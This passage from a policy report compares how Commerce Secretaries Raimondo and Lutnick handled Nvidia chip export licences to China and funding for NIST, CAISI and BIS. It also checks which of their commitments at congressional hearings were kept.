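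Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected at the Senate hearing that China would still get "incredibly powerful chips that they don't otherwise have access to". Raimondo had defined a choke point in almost the same words. Lutnick's test was whether America had something better, and by that test the H200 could go to China once Blackwell had replaced it. Under Raimondo's test, the United States would withhold the H200 until China had an equivalent, even if Nvidia made better chips. Raimondo's department had also allowed some AI chips through, since Nvidia was selling the H20, a much less capable chip than the H200, in China while she was secretary.

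Lutnick also defended the administration's restraint as part of a "delicate balance" in trade talks with China. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked him about the affiliates rule, a security measure that extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own. Without it, a listed company may be able to buy through a subsidiary. The administration had suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. Lutnick called the rule "a smart thing" to consider but said its return depended on the wider trade agreement. Raimondo, by contrast, had put security before commerce in her reply to Clyde.

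In the House the next day, Lutnick said the administration "continuously" discussed "each and every product", Roll Call reported. Members could learn little from that about which products it would approve.

### What happened after Lutnick testified

Lutnick's statement that China had bought no H200s was probably true in April but soon went out of date. On 14 July, Kessler gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee the first official confirmation of shipments. He called the quantity "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026), although BIS had approved about ten Chinese buyers. Legis1, a congressional news service, valued the approved licences at roughly $10 billion.

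Members of both parties challenged Kessler at that hearing. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked about BIS's 31 May guidance, which appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Members also complained that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List for eight months. Raimondo had cited her additions to that list as evidence of success, while Kessler was asking for more enforcement money at a time when additions were frozen.

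By the autumn the shipments were no longer trivial. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The company then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes, so American licensing could no longer hold those chips back, and China's government was now restricting the trade more tightly than the United States was.

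On 19 November Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licence records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Raimondo had been unable to discuss individual licences in public. Companies had applied to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000.

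Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. Some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences, and it is unclear how many of the licensed chips arrived. In Senate testimony, Lutnick said he believed Nvidia had sold no H200s to state-affiliated companies that might pass the technology to the Chinese military. The records still weaken that reassurance, because his government was willing to license sales to companies that its own Defense Department associated with that military.

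Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November BIS issued a rule to restrict this. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

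The rule tightened controls much as Lutnick had urged in 2025, but his department did not take the lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Trump said Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

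## What did Congress fund, and which commitments were kept?

Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on its AI unit in FY2024 and again in FY2026. Raimondo had requested three times as much for FY2025. For FY2026, Congress rejected most of Lutnick's cuts to NIST and gave BIS less than half of the increase he wanted. Raimondo's most easily checked prediction, about limits on American investment in China, came true on time. Several of her promises were to reply privately to a member, and these are much harder to trace.

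### Four years of requests and results

In the table, a dash marks a figure still to be established from that year's bill, committee report or budget papers.

| Fiscal year | Recipient | Request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | AI Safety Institute | Predates the institute | Predates the institute | Predates the institute | Up to $10 million of NIST's funds |
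| FY2024 | NIST | — | — | — | Over 10% below FY2023 |
| FY2024 | BIS | — | — | — | $191 million |
| FY2025 | AI Safety Institute | $30 million | — | Up to $47.7 million of NIST's funds | No increase (continuing resolution) |
| FY2025 | NIST | $1.5 billion | Cut; amount — | — | $1,157 million |
| FY2025 | BIS | $223 million | Cut; amount — | $206 million | $191 million |
| FY2026 | CAISI | — | — | — | Up to $10 million of NIST's funds |
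| FY2026 | NIST | About $832 million | $1,280 million | — | $1,847 million |
| FY2026 | BIS | $303 million | $303 million | — | $235 million |
| FY2027 | CAISI | $27 million | No amount in NIST's part of the bill | — | Pending |
| FY2027 | NIST | $854 million | $1,300 million | $1.1 billion | Pending |
| FY2027 | BIS | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million | Pending |

Congress allowed NIST to spend "up to $10 million" on the AI institute. That wording let NIST use part of its existing budget without raising the total, and it set no minimum. NIST could have spent $2 million on the institute and still complied.

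Congress gave that permission in FY2024 while cutting NIST's total funding by more than 10 percent, so NIST had to take any money for the institute from other work. Two months after the act became law, Raimondo asked the House for three times that ceiling.

House Republicans responded to the FY2025 request with a bill that would have cut both NIST and BIS. There is no evidence that Andrew Clyde's objection to the firearms rule determined the BIS figure. The Senate bill would have allowed up to $47.7 million for the institute, well above the sum Raimondo had mentioned in the House, and given BIS a little under half of the increase she wanted.

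Neither bill became law. A continuing resolution covered the whole year and kept existing programmes near their FY2024 levels, which left BIS at $191 million.

### What the FY2026 law gave NIST

For FY2026, House appropriators agreed to Lutnick's proposed increase for BIS but not his proposed cut to NIST. Their bill would have raised NIST's budget by nearly $123 million, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

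President Trump signed the final act on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The act gave BIS $235 million, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary. That was an increase of $44 million, about 39 percent of the increase Lutnick had sought.

NIST's total funding rose 60 percent, from $1,156.9 million to $1,847.1 million, but very little of the increase was for its regular work. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on the next year's budget, shows that $663.2 million went to one-time projects chosen by members of Congress. Without those projects, NIST received $1,183.9 million, about 2 percent more than in FY2025, when the continuing resolution left such projects out.

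By the same measure, NIST's main research account fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The small overall gain was in construction and maintenance. Congress also kept the Manufacturing Extension Partnership at $175 million.

The instructions on AI are in the explanatory statement that accompanied the act. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, quotes it as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" was apparently for expanding that work through CAISI. NIST must therefore spend at least $55 million on AI, but there is no minimum for CAISI. Congress set the same $10 million ceiling for the AI Safety Institute two years earlier.

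This statement carries more weight than a committee report because Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives it the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a House-Senate conference.

### FY2027 in early December 2026

NIST's budget papers gave a figure for CAISI, though Lutnick's prepared remarks in April 2026 did not. According to the House Science Committee, the administration wanted to add about $16 million, bringing the centre's total to $27 million. The request would also pay for 34 new AI positions at NIST.

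About $11 million of the increase would pay for more evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, covering their performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Promoting such AI is harder to reconcile with neutral measurement, because officials would have to decide which answers reflect American values.

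Lutnick's department requested almost as much for the AI unit as Raimondo had, but within a much smaller NIST budget. The same request would cut quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. NIST's total funding would fall to $853.9 million, which is 54 percent below FY2026 with one-time projects included and about 28 percent below without them.

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would keep the Manufacturing Extension Partnership but accept nearly all of the administration's other proposed cuts to NIST. It would give NIST about $1.3 billion, including $274.6 million for members' local projects and $175 million for the partnership. The remainder is within $4 million of what the administration requested.

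The bill's paragraphs on NIST set no amount for CAISI. Any committee direction on the centre would normally be in the report accompanying the bill. The bill would give BIS the full $450 million that Lutnick requested. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026).

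The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version six months later, on 12 November, in a package of five bills. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for BIS. That would still be $179 million more than in FY2026, about five-sixths of the increase Lutnick wanted. The summary also lists $1.1 billion for NIST. This is probably the whole agency's budget, since the committee's FY2026 summary used the whole-agency total, but the wording is ambiguous.

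Congress has not passed either version. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House had approved a continuing resolution on 1 September to fund the government until 11 December. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, described the final funding levels as still unsettled in November. As of 5 December, Congress had not provided the money for CAISI's expansion or BIS's new agents.

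### The outbound investment rule: kept

Rosa DeLauro had pressed Raimondo for years to limit American investment in Chinese technology. In May 2024, DeLauro asked what the department was doing to carry out President Biden's executive order on such investment. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Raimondo replied that the Treasury was in charge and that, as she understood it, the rule would be finished by the end of the calendar year.

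The Treasury issued its final rule on 28 October 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025, so Raimondo's prediction was correct. The rule can't be credited to her testimony, because the executive order already required it and another department wrote it.

Raimondo had said that her staff were helping the Treasury decide "which pieces of AI should we be most worried about". The Treasury based its rule partly on the amount of computing used to train a system. The rule bans American investment in Chinese development of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data. Investors must notify the Treasury about deals involving some less powerful systems. The rule also covers semiconductors and quantum technology, the other two fields Raimondo named.

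DeLauro also asked how officials would decide which technologies to add to the investment rule later, and mentioned critical minerals and batteries. Raimondo described a computer system for tracking supply chains and asked for about $12 million for the office that ran it. She did not describe a process for adding technologies, so there was no commitment to check.

### Standards for synthetic content: partly kept

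Raimondo told Joseph Morelle that NIST would develop the science of identifying AI-generated material and standards for watermarking it. NIST had already published a draft report on the subject in April 2024, shortly before the hearing, and issued the final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, that November.

The report reviews ways to record where content came from, label it and detect fakes. It also covers methods for preventing AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented, which was much closer to Morelle's concern than Raimondo's answer had been. But it surveys techniques without setting a standard for, for example, how much cropping or compression a watermark must survive.

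Raimondo at least partly kept her promise to develop the science, but the report did not provide the standard she had described. NIST produced the report without the $30 million she had requested for the institute, because Congress never enacted the FY2025 request.

### Promised replies: not traceable

Morelle also asked whether the United States should build a national quantum network, which would carry information in the quantum states of particles. He was concerned about a 2,000-mile Chinese link between Beijing and Shanghai. "A quantum expert I am not," Raimondo said. She offered to follow up and said NIST's specialists would have an opinion.

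It is unclear whether Morelle received that opinion. The online transcript contains no written replies, and the department may have answered by telephone.

More money for quantum research at NIST would not show that anyone had answered Morelle's question about a network either. Raimondo had requested $68 million for quantum work in FY2025, and the House Science Committee's figures imply that NIST had $90 million for it in FY2026, but the two figures may cover different programmes.

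Raimondo made Tony Gonzales a firmer promise. He asked about the backlog at NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which certifies encryption products for government use, and said some cases dated back to 2021. Raimondo said backlogs drove her crazy and added, "I promise you I will get back to you." The online transcript also doesn't show whether she did. Even if NIST later cleared the backlog, that would not prove she had replied.

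Gonzales also wanted to discuss his ideas for keeping American components out of Iranian drones, and Raimondo agreed to follow up with him. There is no public record of a meeting, so this commitment can't be traced either.

Mike Garcia, a California Republican, asked Raimondo whether the government's programme to build chip factories was on schedule. She said she thought the United States could make 20 percent of the world's leading-edge chips by 2030, a prediction that nobody can judge yet.

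### Support for AI legislation: not traceable

Raimondo offered Matt Cartwright her support for AI legislation but did not name a bill, and she left office in January 2025, so her offer can't be checked against anything specific.

Congress has since acted on the abuse that concerned Morelle, though not through his bill. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Raimondo had said she needed a law requiring companies to label AI-generated content, which this act does not do.

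Congress has made less progress on the most advanced AI models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three major proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. This would give the department a power over AI developers that neither secretary had.

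Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a more modest bill to establish the existing AI unit in law. The unit has so far depended on Commerce Department decisions, which is why Lutnick could change its name and remit with an announcement. The House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year.

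That is $7 million less than the administration requested for CAISI in FY2027, and appropriators would still have to provide the money, because an authorization only permits spending. The bill would call the unit the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep its cooperation with companies voluntary, according to the House Science Committee. The bill would also make it harder for a later secretary to close the unit.

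### Lutnick's record in the House

The written accounts of Lutnick's two House hearings contain no AI-related promise to a named member, but they cover only some of his answers, and the videos may show one. It is too early to conclude that he made no such promise or that he broke one.

Members cannot yet check his prediction that BIS's new agents would bring in more in fines than they cost, because Congress has not provided the money to hire them.
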